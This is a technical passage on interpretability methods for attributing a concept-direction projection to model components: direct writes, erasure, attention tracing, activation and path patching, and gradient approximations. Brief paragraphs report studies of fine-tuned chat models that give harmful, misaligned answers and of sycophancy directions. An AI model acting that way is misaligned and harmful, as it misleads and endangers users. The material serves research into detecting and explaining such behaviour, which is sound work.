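Because so many writes cancel, the number of components needed to account for a prediction depends on how the total is defined. Oskin counted how many components it takes, starting with the largest, to reach 90% of the total. The median was 53 for the net total and 23,971 for the sum of the absolute values of all writes. Oskin prefers the net total and regards the opposing writes as general maintenance of the residual stream rather than as a competing computation. Removal tests give this view some support,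 since removing a median of 13 top-ranked components changed the prediction, while removing the same number at random rarely did.

These measurements concern logits, and the ratios should be smaller for whole heads and MLP layers, because opposing neurons in the same layer offset each other before the dot product is taken. But whole components can also cancel each other. Siu and colleagues found MLP layers that write against the refusal direction. A simple precaution is to report the sum of absolute writes next to the net total. In the four-component example, these are 9.5 and 8.5 on the positive prompt, close enough that percentages of the net total are meaningful. If three components wrote 40, 30 and −66, the net total would be 4 and the first component's share would be 1,000%.

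Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints that some components erase what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a model with four layers of eight heads. To follow a component's output $c$ through the residual stream $x$, they used the projection ratio

$$\frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

which is about 1 while the output is intact and about 0 once it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the values that these six heads copy, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The later heads were therefore responding to the early head's output, and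 did not just happen to write the opposite.

This erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading. Janiak and colleagues built four prompts on which the early head seemed to favour the correct next word, such as "bottom" over "top" in a sentence about a cupboard. Replacing the head's input with unrelated text left its apparent contribution unchanged, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. Across ordinary text, the early head's contributions correlated at −0.70 with those of the erasing heads, which removed 61% of its contribution on average.

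The study covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't establish how common erasure is. Subtracting the negative prompts would probably have removed this artefact, since the head wrote much the same thing whatever the text. Subtraction wouldn't help if both the write and its erasure varied with the concept. A component might then get +5.0 and its eraser −4.5, and only 0.5 would reach later layers. Reading the direction before the erasing layer would show only the +5.0. Computing the projection ratio of each top-ranked component at several later layers guards against this, although a high ratio can also mean that another component has written the same content again.

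A component's direct write doesn't include its effect on what later components write. If the four-component model had an earlier head C that wrote nothing along $v$ but raised head B's write on the positive prompt from −2.0 to −0.5, direct attribution would assign the whole 1.5 increase to B.

One of Oskin's experiments suggests that measuring only direct writes can leave out much of a computation. For 115 predictions, Oskin searched for small sets of components that could reproduce the predicted token when all other components at that position were set to zero. The search restored components that supplied inputs to those already in the set, then removed any that weren't needed, leaving a median of eight. Sets of the same size made up of the largest direct contributors reproduced the token in only 7% of cases. Many of these contributors presumably wrote little once the components that supply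 their inputs were set to zero.

Direct writes also overstate the effect of removing a component. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their summed contributions, because the remaining components changed their outputs and compensated for the rest. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend averaging direct attributions over varied prompts and combining them with activation patching, which replaces a component's output and lets later components respond to the change.

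## Tracing a head's write back to earlier tokens

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its direct write splits exactly into one term per token. At the position where we read the projection, the head gives each source token $s$ a weight $\alpha_s$, and the weights add up to 1. The head's value matrix $V_h$ shrinks the source token's normalised residual stream $x_s$ to the head's own size, and its block of the output matrix, $W_h$, maps the result back to full size. The direct write is then

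$$v \cdot a_h = \sum_s \alpha_s \, v \cdot (W_h V_h x_s)$$

We call the dot product on the right the token's mapped projection. It is what the head would write if it attended only to that token.

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to build a bomb, and head A from the four-component example writes 3.0 along a refusal direction at the end of the prompt:

| Source token | Attention weight | Mapped projection | Write |
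|---|---|---|---|
| "bomb" | 0.6 | 4.5 | 2.70 |
| "build" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| "a" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 3.00 |

"Bomb" supplies 90% of the write but gets only 60% of the attention, so attention weights alone are a poor substitute for this calculation. Any bias on the value vectors again needs its own term. That term is the same whatever the attention pattern, because the attention weights add up to 1.

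### Pulling the direction back through the head

Moving the matrices to the other side of the dot product turns the mapped projection into an ordinary projection:

$$v \cdot (W_h V_h x_s) = u \cdot x_s, \qquad u = V_h^\top W_h^\top v$$

The vector $u$ is a new direction at the source token, and everything that applies to $v$ also applies to $u$. For example, the 2.70 at "bomb" might split into 0.40 from the embedding, 2.00 from an early MLP layer and 0.30 from an earlier head. That head's 0.30 splits over the tokens it attended to, and the same process can be repeated back to the embeddings.

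Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, described this step for chains of heads. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the products $W_h V_h$ of an earlier and a later head, the direction at the start of the chain is $(M_2 M_1)^\top v$. They took $v$ from differences between output logits, but the formula holds for any $v$. Each head normalises its input first, and they found that ignoring this barely changed their directions, with a cosine of at least 0.998 between the two versions. The direction's length does depend on the normalisation, so one again fixes the scale at its value from the run.

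The direction $u$ can be quite different from $v$. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of the French word "petit". A small set of heads read features for "small" and wrote features for "large". Searching the earlier tokens for a high projection onto a "large" direction would miss the token that these heads read. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes heads that turn "large" into "small".

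One can also examine $u$ without running a prompt by taking its dot product with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) calls the resulting list a de-embedding. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, the top entries were word endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the feature responds to Polish and other European surnames. The list covers only what the embeddings contribute directly, so it is most informative for heads in early layers.

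The exact procedure stops at MLP layers because they are not linear. Dunefsky and Cohan use a gradient to continue through them, and Dunefsky and colleagues replace them with transcoders, sparse models trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input.

### A source token is more than its word

Kissane and colleagues built an early version of this recursion using their sparse autoencoders for attention layers. They split a feature's value over source tokens, then split the residual stream at one of those tokens into features of a second autoencoder. They then traced these features to the components that wrote them and repeated the process from there. They held attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, and their tool follows connections only from one attention layer to another.

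One of Kissane and colleagues' examples is the unfinished sentence "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". For a layer-10 feature at the last token, the largest positive contributions came from "is" (0.52), "friend" (0.31) and "Dave" (0.11), while the first token contributed −0.27. The later heads collected information about Dave that had already moved to "is", although "is" itself seems to explain nearly all of the net total of 0.56. Kissane and colleagues found this by going further back, to an early attention layer that had written a feature at "is" that is active on words following "Dave".

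The residual feature followed in the trace accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.52, and the largest single item, 0.13, was the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Even so, the example shows that a table of source tokens lists the positions a head read, which may not be the words that mattered. The later the head's layer, the more information from other words each position is likely to hold. Crediting words rather than positions requires continuing the trace back to the embeddings.

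### What fixed attention leaves out

All of this treats the attention weights as given. It shows what a head moved, but not why the head attended to that token.

The bomb example shows how much this can hide. Suppose head A writes 0.5 on the matched negative prompt "How do I paint a shed?", with the same weights as before but a mapped projection of 0.33 at "shed". The drop of 2.5 comes entirely from the content of the last word, and the split by source token explains it well. Now suppose the negative prompt is "How do I defuse a bomb?", and "bomb" still has a mapped projection of 4.5. The head puts 0.72 of its weight on the first token, whose mapped projection is 0, and only 0.08 on "bomb". With 0.1 on each of the other two words, it again writes 0.5. The prompts differ only in the verb, but the split on the positive prompt attributes just 0.24 to "build".

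When the tokens of two prompts match up, one can separate these cases exactly. Write $m$ for a mapped projection, and mark the two prompts with + and −. The change in one token's term is

$$\alpha^+ m^+ - \alpha^- m^- = (\alpha^+ - \alpha^-)\,\frac{m^+ + m^-}{2} + (m^+ - m^-)\,\frac{\alpha^+ + \alpha^-}{2}$$

The first product in the sum is due to attention and the second to content. For "bomb" in the "defuse" pair, attention accounts for 0.52 × 4.5 = 2.34 and content accounts for 0. A researcher can use this split to decide whether the attention weights need explaining.

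Which heads attend to a token can sometimes fully explain why two answers differ. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku two yes-or-no questions, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both cases, the features leading to the answer got strong inputs from fairly generic noun features at "banana". These noun features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. However, different heads carried them. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set did when it didn't match.

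### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

To explain attention weights, Kamath and colleagues go back to the scores behind them. A head computes a score for each source token and passes all the scores through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. If $Q_h$ and $K_h$ are the head's query and key matrices, the score between the reading position $t$ and the source $s$ is, up to a constant scale,

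$$S_{ts} = x_t^\top Q_h^\top K_h x_s$$

The score is linear in each of the two vectors. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, multiplying out gives

$$S_{ts} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\; d_i^\top Q_h^\top K_h d_j + \text{terms with a bias or error}$$

Each entry in the double sum is the contribution of one feature at the reading position paired with one feature at the source token. The entries, bias terms and error terms add up exactly to the score. For head A at "bomb", a score of 5.0 might consist of 3.0 from "asks for instructions" paired with "weapon", 1.5 from the query-side bias paired with "weapon", and 0.5 from everything else. The 1.5 from the bias would mean that the head tends to attend to weapons whatever the question is.

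The researchers found a similar bias when Haiku answered multiple-choice questions. The relevant heads always favoured "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice. In the banana example, pairs of colour and banana features drove the scores. Reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The intervention changed only where the heads attended, so it is good evidence that the attention scores mattered on this prompt.

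A second calculation shows which heads carried information from one feature to another. Kamath and colleagues call it a head loading:

$$f_i(s)\, f_j(t) \left(d_j^\top W_h V_h d_i\right) \alpha_s$$

Replacing $f_j(t)\, d_j$ with a concept direction $v$ gives the part of the head's direct write that comes from feature $i$ at token $s$. A researcher can therefore rank heads and source tokens by direct write, then explain the attention scores only for the largest entries.

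The main weakness is that the method explains attention scores rather than attention weights. Adding 3.0 to the score of every source token leaves all the weights unchanged, so a feature pair that adds 3.0 everywhere doesn't explain why the head attended to "bomb". Subtracting the pair's average contribution over the source tokens helps. Kamath and colleagues compute contributions at every position, including negative ones, but finding the important inhibitory effects still takes manual inspection. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to token position, so position affects the score without appearing as a feature.

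Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measure effects on the attention weight. They factor each head's score matrix $Q_h^\top K_h$ into pairs of directions, then rank every combination of an earlier component and one such direction by a gradient-based estimate of its effect on the weight. They remove these combinations one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for every head found along the way gives a graph. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the graph had 85 components on average, compared with 205 for the method's predecessor. An automated test found a usable short description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The removals test effects on the attention weight, so showing that the projection depends on that weight requires a separate test.

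*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find features for this job without autoencoders. The method pairs each query with a key that matches it on some property and with another that doesn't, keeping everything else the same. The difference between the average query-key products in the two cases isolates the few directions that carry the property. The method also shows how much of a score these directions leave unexplained. In small heads trained on artificial data, it recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties it tracked. Otherwise, the properties shared dimensions and the counts were wrong. The paper leaves open how often this happens in real models.

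### Following keys, queries and values

*Every Component Is a Lookup* handles attention inside the recursion by treating a head as a lookup table in which the scores select among stored values. It passes credit back to whatever produced both the scores and the values. The procedure starts from logits, but it also works from a concept direction if one uses the components' direct writes as the starting credit.

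The credit that arrives at a head first splits over source tokens, as in the bomb example. Each token's share then splits equally into three branches, so the 2.70 at "bomb" becomes 0.90 for each. Within a branch, every earlier component $j$ gets credit in proportion to its share of a quantity from the run. If $c_j(s)$ is the component's output at position $s$, these quantities are:

| Branch | Component's share of | Formula | Continues at |
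|---|---|---|---|
| Key | the score, through the source token | $x_t^\top Q_h^\top K_h\, c_j(s)$ | source token |
| Query | the score, through the reading position | $c_j(t)^\top Q_h^\top K_h\, x_s$ | reading position |
| Value | the value vector | $(V_h c_j(s)) \cdot (V_h x_s)$ | source token |

The query branch can give credit to the verb "build". If an earlier head moved information from "build" to the end of the prompt, and that information raised the score for "bomb", that head gets part of the 0.90.

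Proportional shares become huge when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. To prevent this, the method divides contributions $r_j$ not by their sum but by a number with the same sign and the size

$$\max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|,\; 0.8 \sum_j |r_j|\Big)$$

With contributions of 5 and −4, ordinary shares would be 500% and −400%. The floor changes them to 69% and −56%, which add up to only 14%, so most of the credit is lost at this step. In a test on 15 short prompts, the token rankings were no better than chance without a floor and worked about equally well with any floor setting from 0.2 to 2.0.

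On the Mary-and-John task, the method agreed with earlier patching work, which had shown that the heads that turn the name movers away from "John" act through the name movers' queries. In the query branch, heads from this group appeared in every trace, with a median rank of 1, compared with 48% of traces and a median rank of 10 in the key branch. These ranks exclude first-layer heads, which got a lot of credit on every prompt, including control prompts where no name was repeated. Subtracting the credit on matched negative prompts is therefore as important here as it is for direct writes.

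A more serious drawback for explaining a concept direction is that the method uses $v$ only at the start. Suppose the value vector at a token is (10, 1) and only the second coordinate maps onto $v$. Component P wrote (10, 0) and component Q wrote (0, 1). Pulling $v$ back gives Q all the credit, whereas the value branch gives P 100/101 of it. The equal split between branches is also a convention rather than something measured. Pulling $v$ back is better for explaining what a head moved, and the key and query branches are most useful for suggesting which earlier components to test as causes of the head's attention.

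### The first token and the number of paths

Many heads put much of their attention weight on the first token while copying almost nothing from it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* compared two ways of dividing credit among tokens, by attention weight alone and by each token's contribution to the output. The first token received the most credit in 32% of Mary-and-John prompts when only attention weight was used. It never received the most when credit was based on contribution, though it still got 19% of the positive credit on average.

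A language model of this kind computes the residual stream at each position from only that token and the ones before it, so the residual stream at the first token is the same in every prompt that begins with that token. With $v$ fixed, the first token's mapped projection is therefore a constant for each head, and its term can change between prompts only if its weight does. The −0.27 in the Dave example therefore can't reflect any information about Dave stored at that position. Every token in a fixed system prompt at the start of a conversation also has a constant mapped projection for each head, so its term can change only through its weight.

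The number of paths is a harder problem. At each layer, a path can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. In GPT-2 small, that gives 13 options per layer and 371,293 paths over five layers, before counting the choice of source tokens or any MLP layers. Dunefsky and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring paths after each step, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* drops any credit below 0.001 when it lists paths. Both methods can miss many small contributions that have a large total, since a thousand paths with a credit of 0.0009 each add up to 0.9.

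Kamath and colleagues avoid long chains of heads by placing autoencoder features at every layer, so that each connection passes through at most one head. The drawback is that connections through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

A single backward pass can compute each token's total contribution to the projection without listing individual paths. It holds attention and normalisation fixed, uses a local linear approximation at the MLP layers, and sums over all paths from each embedding to the projection. Comparing the contributions of the listed paths with these totals shows how much of each token's contribution the list covers.

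## Patching components and paths with the projection as the metric

The methods so far analyse activations from ordinary runs of the model, whereas activation patching changes a run. The researcher replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt, recomputes the rest of the forward pass, and measures the projection again. The change in the projection includes the component's indirect effect through later components, which its direct write leaves out.

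### Patching one component

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three kinds of run, in which the measured quantity comes from the model's output. With a projection instead, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a positive prompt (the clean run). Record every component's output, and the projection at the chosen layer and token position.
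2. Run the model on a matched negative prompt (the corrupted run) and record the same things.
3. Run the positive prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with its value from the corrupted run. Let all later components compute their outputs as usual.
4. Subtract the new projection from the clean one. The difference is the component's total effect.

Steps 3 and 4 must then be repeated for every other component, which takes one run per component. Each run can stop at the chosen layer because later layers don't affect the projection. A convenient place to patch a head is its result before the output matrix. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches there because some models share keys and values among several heads, and overwriting a shared key or value would change every head that uses it.

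In the four-component example, suppose heads A and B are in the same layer and MLP M comes after them. Replacing A's output with its value from the negative prompt lowers A's direct write from 3.0 to 0.5. M then receives a different residual stream and writes 3.7 instead of 4.0. The projection falls from 8.5 to 5.7, so A's total effect is 2.8, or 62% of the 4.5 gap between the prompts.

Total effects don't have to add up to the gap, unlike differences in direct writes. Suppose that overwriting B's output lowers the projection by 1.5 directly and by another 0.4 through M, and that overwriting M's output lowers it by 0.5. The three total effects are then 2.8, 1.9 and 0.5, which add up to 5.2, because a change in M's output counts toward both M's total effect and those of the heads that caused it.

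### Corrupted values in a clean run, and the reverse

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the procedure above noising, because it puts corrupted values into a clean run. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. A component's direct effect is the same either way (2.5 for head A), but its indirect effect can differ, because later components also respond to everything else in the run. If A's clean output raises M's write only from 3.5 to 3.6 in the corrupted run, A's total effect is 2.6 under denoising, compared with 2.8 under noising.

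The two procedures can disagree completely when components act jointly or can replace each other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. Suppose heads P and Q write nothing along $v$ themselves, but send signals to an MLP layer that can write 2.0. Both signals are present in the clean run and absent in the corrupted run. Patching P alone then has these effects:

| Patch | MLP needs both signals | MLP needs either signal |
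|---|---|---|
| Corrupted P into the clean run | −2.0 | 0 |
| Clean P into the corrupted run | 0 | +2.0 |

Noising finds components that the projection depends on when everything else is clean, and denoising finds components that can restore it when everything else is corrupted. A head that matters only under noising probably acts jointly with other components, while a head that matters only under denoising probably has a substitute.

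Patching one component at a time can also miss a group entirely. If the MLP layer needed signals from any two of three heads, restoring or removing one head's signal would have no effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar majority vote. Any majority of the voters is enough to reproduce the result, so a set that reproduces it may still be incomplete. Patching several heads together can expose such groups.

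Denoising tends to favour late components, because their clean outputs already contain the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer. Restoring only the head's output or only the embedding of "Peace" doesn't, so denoising finds only the neuron, while noising finds all three.

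Real models also contain backup heads, which start contributing when another head stops. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such compensation made up for about 70% of a component's lost effect. With that much compensation before the chosen layer, noising a head with a direct effect of 2.5 would lower the projection by only 0.75. Comparing the total effect with the direct effect reveals the compensation.

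### Path patching

Head A's output reaches the projection directly through the residual stream and indirectly through M. Path patching changes A's output along one of these paths and leaves the other path unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in their work on the Mary-and-John task, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to any set of paths. Their method copies every shared part of the computation separately for each component that reads it, so each path can receive its own input.

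In practice, isolating a path means freezing the components that are not on it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, freezes a state by recording it in the unedited run and writing it back over the patch. In the four-component example, the clean run and three patched runs have these direct writes:

| Run | Embedding | A | B | M | Projection | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
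| Clean | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | |
| A corrupted, M recomputed | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| A corrupted, M frozen | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| A corrupted only in M's input | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 0.3 |

To measure the path through M in the last row, we first compute M's output from a residual stream that contains A's corrupted output. We then put M's new output into a run where A and everything else keep their clean values.

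The direct path doesn't need a patched run at all. With everything else frozen, only A's own term in the sum changes. If $a_A$ and $a_A'$ are A's clean and corrupted outputs, the drop is

$$v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_A' = 3.0 - 0.5 = 2.5$$

This is the difference in A's direct writes, which we already have from the two recorded runs. It is exact for a direction on the raw residual stream, whatever the model does elsewhere, so patching is worth the extra compute only for indirect effects. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a similar shortcut for logits. It swaps a component's output in the residual stream just before the final normalisation to get the direct effect, then subtracts this from the total effect to get the indirect effect.

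A single ordinary patch also shows which components wrote the indirect part. If we record all the direct writes during the patched run, their changes add up exactly to the change in the projection. Here, M's write fell by 0.3 and B's didn't change, so the whole indirect effect came through M.

This doesn't show how A affected M. Suppose another head, D, sits between them. M's write may have changed because M reads A's output directly, or because M reads D's output, which A has changed. Freezing D while A's corrupted output goes into M separates the two. If M's write then falls by only 0.1, the remaining 0.2 of the drop depends on D's response.

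When the receiving component is a head, one can patch its queries, keys or values separately. For example, head A writes less on "How do I defuse a bomb?" than on "How do I build a bomb?" because it attends less to "bomb". Patching only A's queries tests whether information at the end of the prompt caused this shift in attention, and patching only its keys tests whether information at the source tokens did.

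Researchers usually start path patching at the output and work backwards. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025), a study of models that rank search results, first finds the heads that affect the output directly, then looks for the components that send information to those heads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used this method to identify four groups of heads in a task about which box holds which object. Among these, late heads raise the logit of the right object, middle-layer heads send the object's position to the late heads, and another group passes positional information to the middle-layer heads. When the target is a projection, the differences in direct writes replace the first round of this search.

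A plausible chain of heads can leave out much of the computation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction, the ability to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. In this account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this account scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% means doing no better than if the two later heads didn't matter and 100% means matching the model's loss on every token. Adding paths for longer matches, other first-layer heads and a general tendency to repeat earlier words raised the score to 73.5%.

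### A projection compared with a logit

Heimersheim and Nanda list the projection onto a probe among the internal quantities that can serve as a patching metric. One advantage of the projection is that it is continuous and linear, so a component that writes 0.5 along $v$ adds 0.5 to it whatever its starting value. By contrast, raising a logit by 2 may increase the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. On the Mary-and-John task, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of two heads that write against the correct name when they used a probability metric, but detected both when they used the difference between the two names' logits. That logit difference is also continuous and mostly linear, so the projection's advantage over it must come from some other property.

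The projection at an intermediate layer is closer to the components under study than the logits are. Dozens of layers may lie between a middle-layer head and the logits, and they can amplify, cancel or compensate for the head's effect. The projection is unaffected by any layers after the one where it is measured.

Patching with a projection metric also works when the model never states the concept. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of a small chat model, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All three also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. No single next token expresses this tendency, so they used the difference between mean activations over misaligned and aligned answers as the direction. They copied one head's output at a time from a fine-tuned model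 into the original model on the same prompt and measured the change in cosine similarity with the direction at layer 23.

Of the 368 heads Haseeb and Tahir tested, three were among the top five for all three models. When they replaced each model's top five heads with the original model's versions, the share of misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical model, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers gave averages of 34%, 55% and 43%. The test used only nine prompts with 16 answers each, but it shows that ranking heads by an internal direction can find ones that affect whole answers.

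For attribution, the dot product is again a better metric than the cosine. If the projection is 8.5 and the residual stream has length 20, the cosine is 0.425. A patch that removes unrelated content and shortens the residual stream to 17 raises the cosine to 0.5 without changing the projection.

The main disadvantage of using a projection as the metric is that it can change without changing the model's behaviour, which may depend mostly on other parts of the residual stream. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested this by replacing only the projection with its value from another run. This removed 30% of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers, while replacing the whole residual stream at that layer removed 81%. They also found 50 connections whose removal cut the sycophancy score from 80 to 46. These connections recovered only 8.7% of the difference in projection, so ranking connections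 by their effect on the projection could easily miss them.

A researcher can run the same kind of check on any direction. If $v$ has length one, the edit is

$$x' = x + (v \cdot x_{\text{other}} - v \cdot x)\, v$$

where $x_{\text{other}}$ is the residual stream from the comparison run. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses an edit of this kind on multiple-choice questions. It patches the projection and measures behaviour, whereas attribution patches components and measures the projection.

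### Practical faults

Patching matches tokens by position, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. If the negative prompt has one extra token early on, a patch at the sixth token may put the output from "a" where the output from "bomb" should go. Zhang and Nanda avoid this by replacing key words with similar ones of equal token length. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues paired movie review phrases with equal numbers of tokens. Prompts with the same number of words can still differ in token count, because the tokenizer may split one verb into two tokens and leave another whole.

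A patch at the wrong position can make an important head look irrelevant. In one task Tigges and colleagues studied, head outputs had a causal effect at the word "movie" but not at the earlier adjective and verb that expressed the sentiment. It is safer to patch each head at all positions first, then patch the top-ranked heads at single positions. Even when the position is right, the model may respond to the patch by attending elsewhere. When Tigges and colleagues patched the information stored at commas, they froze the attention weights so that the model couldn't stop attending to the commas.

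Some patches change the projection only because they disrupt the computation. If the projection is 4.0 in the corrupted run but averages 6.0 on ordinary text, a disruptive patch may push it towards 6.0 and look like a partial recovery. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses two controls that can detect this. One patches the same heads with outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, and the other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads. A real effect should be larger than the effect of either control.

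Averages can hide effects of opposite sign. If a patch lowers the projection by 3 on half the prompts and raises it by 3 on the rest, the mean effect is 0 and the mean absolute effect is 3. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about this cancellation but also describe a use for it. When a model is asked which of two animals is bigger, its tendency to favour common words can affect the answer. Adding matching questions about which is smaller makes that tendency cancel out on average. Reporting both the mean and the mean absolute effect reveals any cancellation. One can then look for what distinguishes the prompts with positive effects from those with negative ones.

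As with direct writes, percentages become huge when the total is small, so a prompt pair with a tiny gap can dominate an average. Haseeb and Tahir ranked heads by the raw change and calculated percentages only for prompts where the gap was not close to zero. Dividing the average effect by the average gap also prevents this.

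## Gradient approximations to patching: cost and error

Exact patching takes a separate run to measure each component's effect. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by treating the model as linear near one run. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed the technique for quantities computed from the logits, but it works for anything that has a gradient, including a projection onto the concept direction.

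### The gradient of a projection

The gradient of the projection with respect to a component's output shows how fast the projection changes as each entry of that output changes. Attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between the two runs:

$$\text{score}(c) = (c - c') \cdot \nabla_c (v \cdot x)$$

Here $c$ is the component's clean output, $c'$ is its corrupted output, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The score estimates how far the projection would drop if $c'$ replaced $c$. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component. It starts at the target layer, where the gradient of $v \cdot x$ with respect to $x$ is $v$, and works back towards the embeddings.

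For a component at the token position where we read the projection, the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_c (v \cdot x) = v + J^\top v$$

The matrix $J$ holds the partial derivatives of $R(c)$, the sum of what later components write. The score is therefore

$$v \cdot (c - c') + v \cdot J(c - c')$$

The term on the left, the difference in direct writes, is exact, and only the indirect effect is approximate. Suppose corrupting head A in the four-component example lowers M's write by 0.3, but the gradient estimate of that drop is 0.2. A's score is then 2.7 instead of 2.8. A component at an earlier token position has no direct write where we read the projection, so its whole score is an estimate.

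The indirect part is also exact if everything downstream responds linearly, as a later head does when its attention weights and normalisation scale stay the same. It is inaccurate when attention shifts, when an MLP neuron moves along a curved part of its activation function, or when the patch changes a normalisation scale. For logits in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the approximation was good for attention heads and most layer outputs but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Replacing the whole residual stream is too large a change for a linear approximation through normalisation to be accurate. The first MLP layer in this model acts like a second embedding, and embeddings probably have a more discrete structure that a linear approximation can't capture.

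### The saturation problem

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose mapped projections are 5 and 0. If $s$ is the first token's attention score minus the second's, the head writes $5\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the sigmoid. An earlier component E raises $s$ from −4 in the corrupted run to 6 in the clean run. Corrupting E's output lowers the head's write from 4.99 to 0.09.

| Method | Effect of E |
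|---|---|
| Exact patching | 4.90 |
| Gradient from the clean run | 0.12 |
| Gradient from the corrupted run | 0.88 |
| Average gradient at five midpoints | 4.90 |

The sigmoid is almost flat at both ends. At $s = 6$ its slope, multiplied by 5, is 0.0123, and multiplying that by the change of 10 in $s$ gives 0.12. The head gets the correct score, because its direct write differs by 4.90. Only the score for E, which caused the shift in attention, is far too low.

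Computing the gradient in both runs takes one more backward pass and exposes the problem here, since the two estimates differ by a factor of seven. But this check can miss an error, for example if $s$ went from −5 to 5. Both gradients would then give an estimate of 0.33, while the true effect would be 4.93.

Gradients can also overestimate the effect of patching. If $s$ is 0 in the clean run and −10 in the corrupted run, the clean gradient gives an estimate of 12.5, but the true effect is 2.5.

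### Methods that repair particular faults

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each connection between components separately, to show which later components pass on a component's effect. A single score per component doesn't show this. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the EAP score as the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. The scores of a component's outgoing connections add up to its attribution patching score. When the target is a projection, the connection from A directly to the projection gets 2.5, the exact difference in direct writes, and the connection from A to M gets the estimated 0.2.

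EAP-IG addresses saturation by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean runs. The usual version mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions and runs the model on each mixture. In the saturation example, averaging the gradients at the five midpoints, $s$ = −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, gives an estimate of 4.90. But this assumes that $s$ changes evenly as the embeddings change. If E switches abruptly, so that $s$ is still −4 at the first four mixtures and 6 at the last, the estimate is only 0.73. Using more mixtures may not help, because the method averages the slope evenly over the embeddings rather than over $s$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists other variants, including EAP-GP, which also aims for better estimates, and PEAP, which scores connections between token positions.

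AtP*, a method by Kramár and colleagues (2024), corrects two faults in attribution patching. To handle saturated attention, it recomputes the attention weights exactly for patched queries and keys, and uses gradients only for what follows. In the example, this would give the right answer for patching the head's query, but the estimate for E would still use an ordinary gradient. The second fault is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of 2.5 and an indirect effect of −2.4, a small error in the estimate can change the sign of the total. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and averages the absolute scores. With a projection, listing the difference in direct writes next to the score also reveals such components, with no extra computation.

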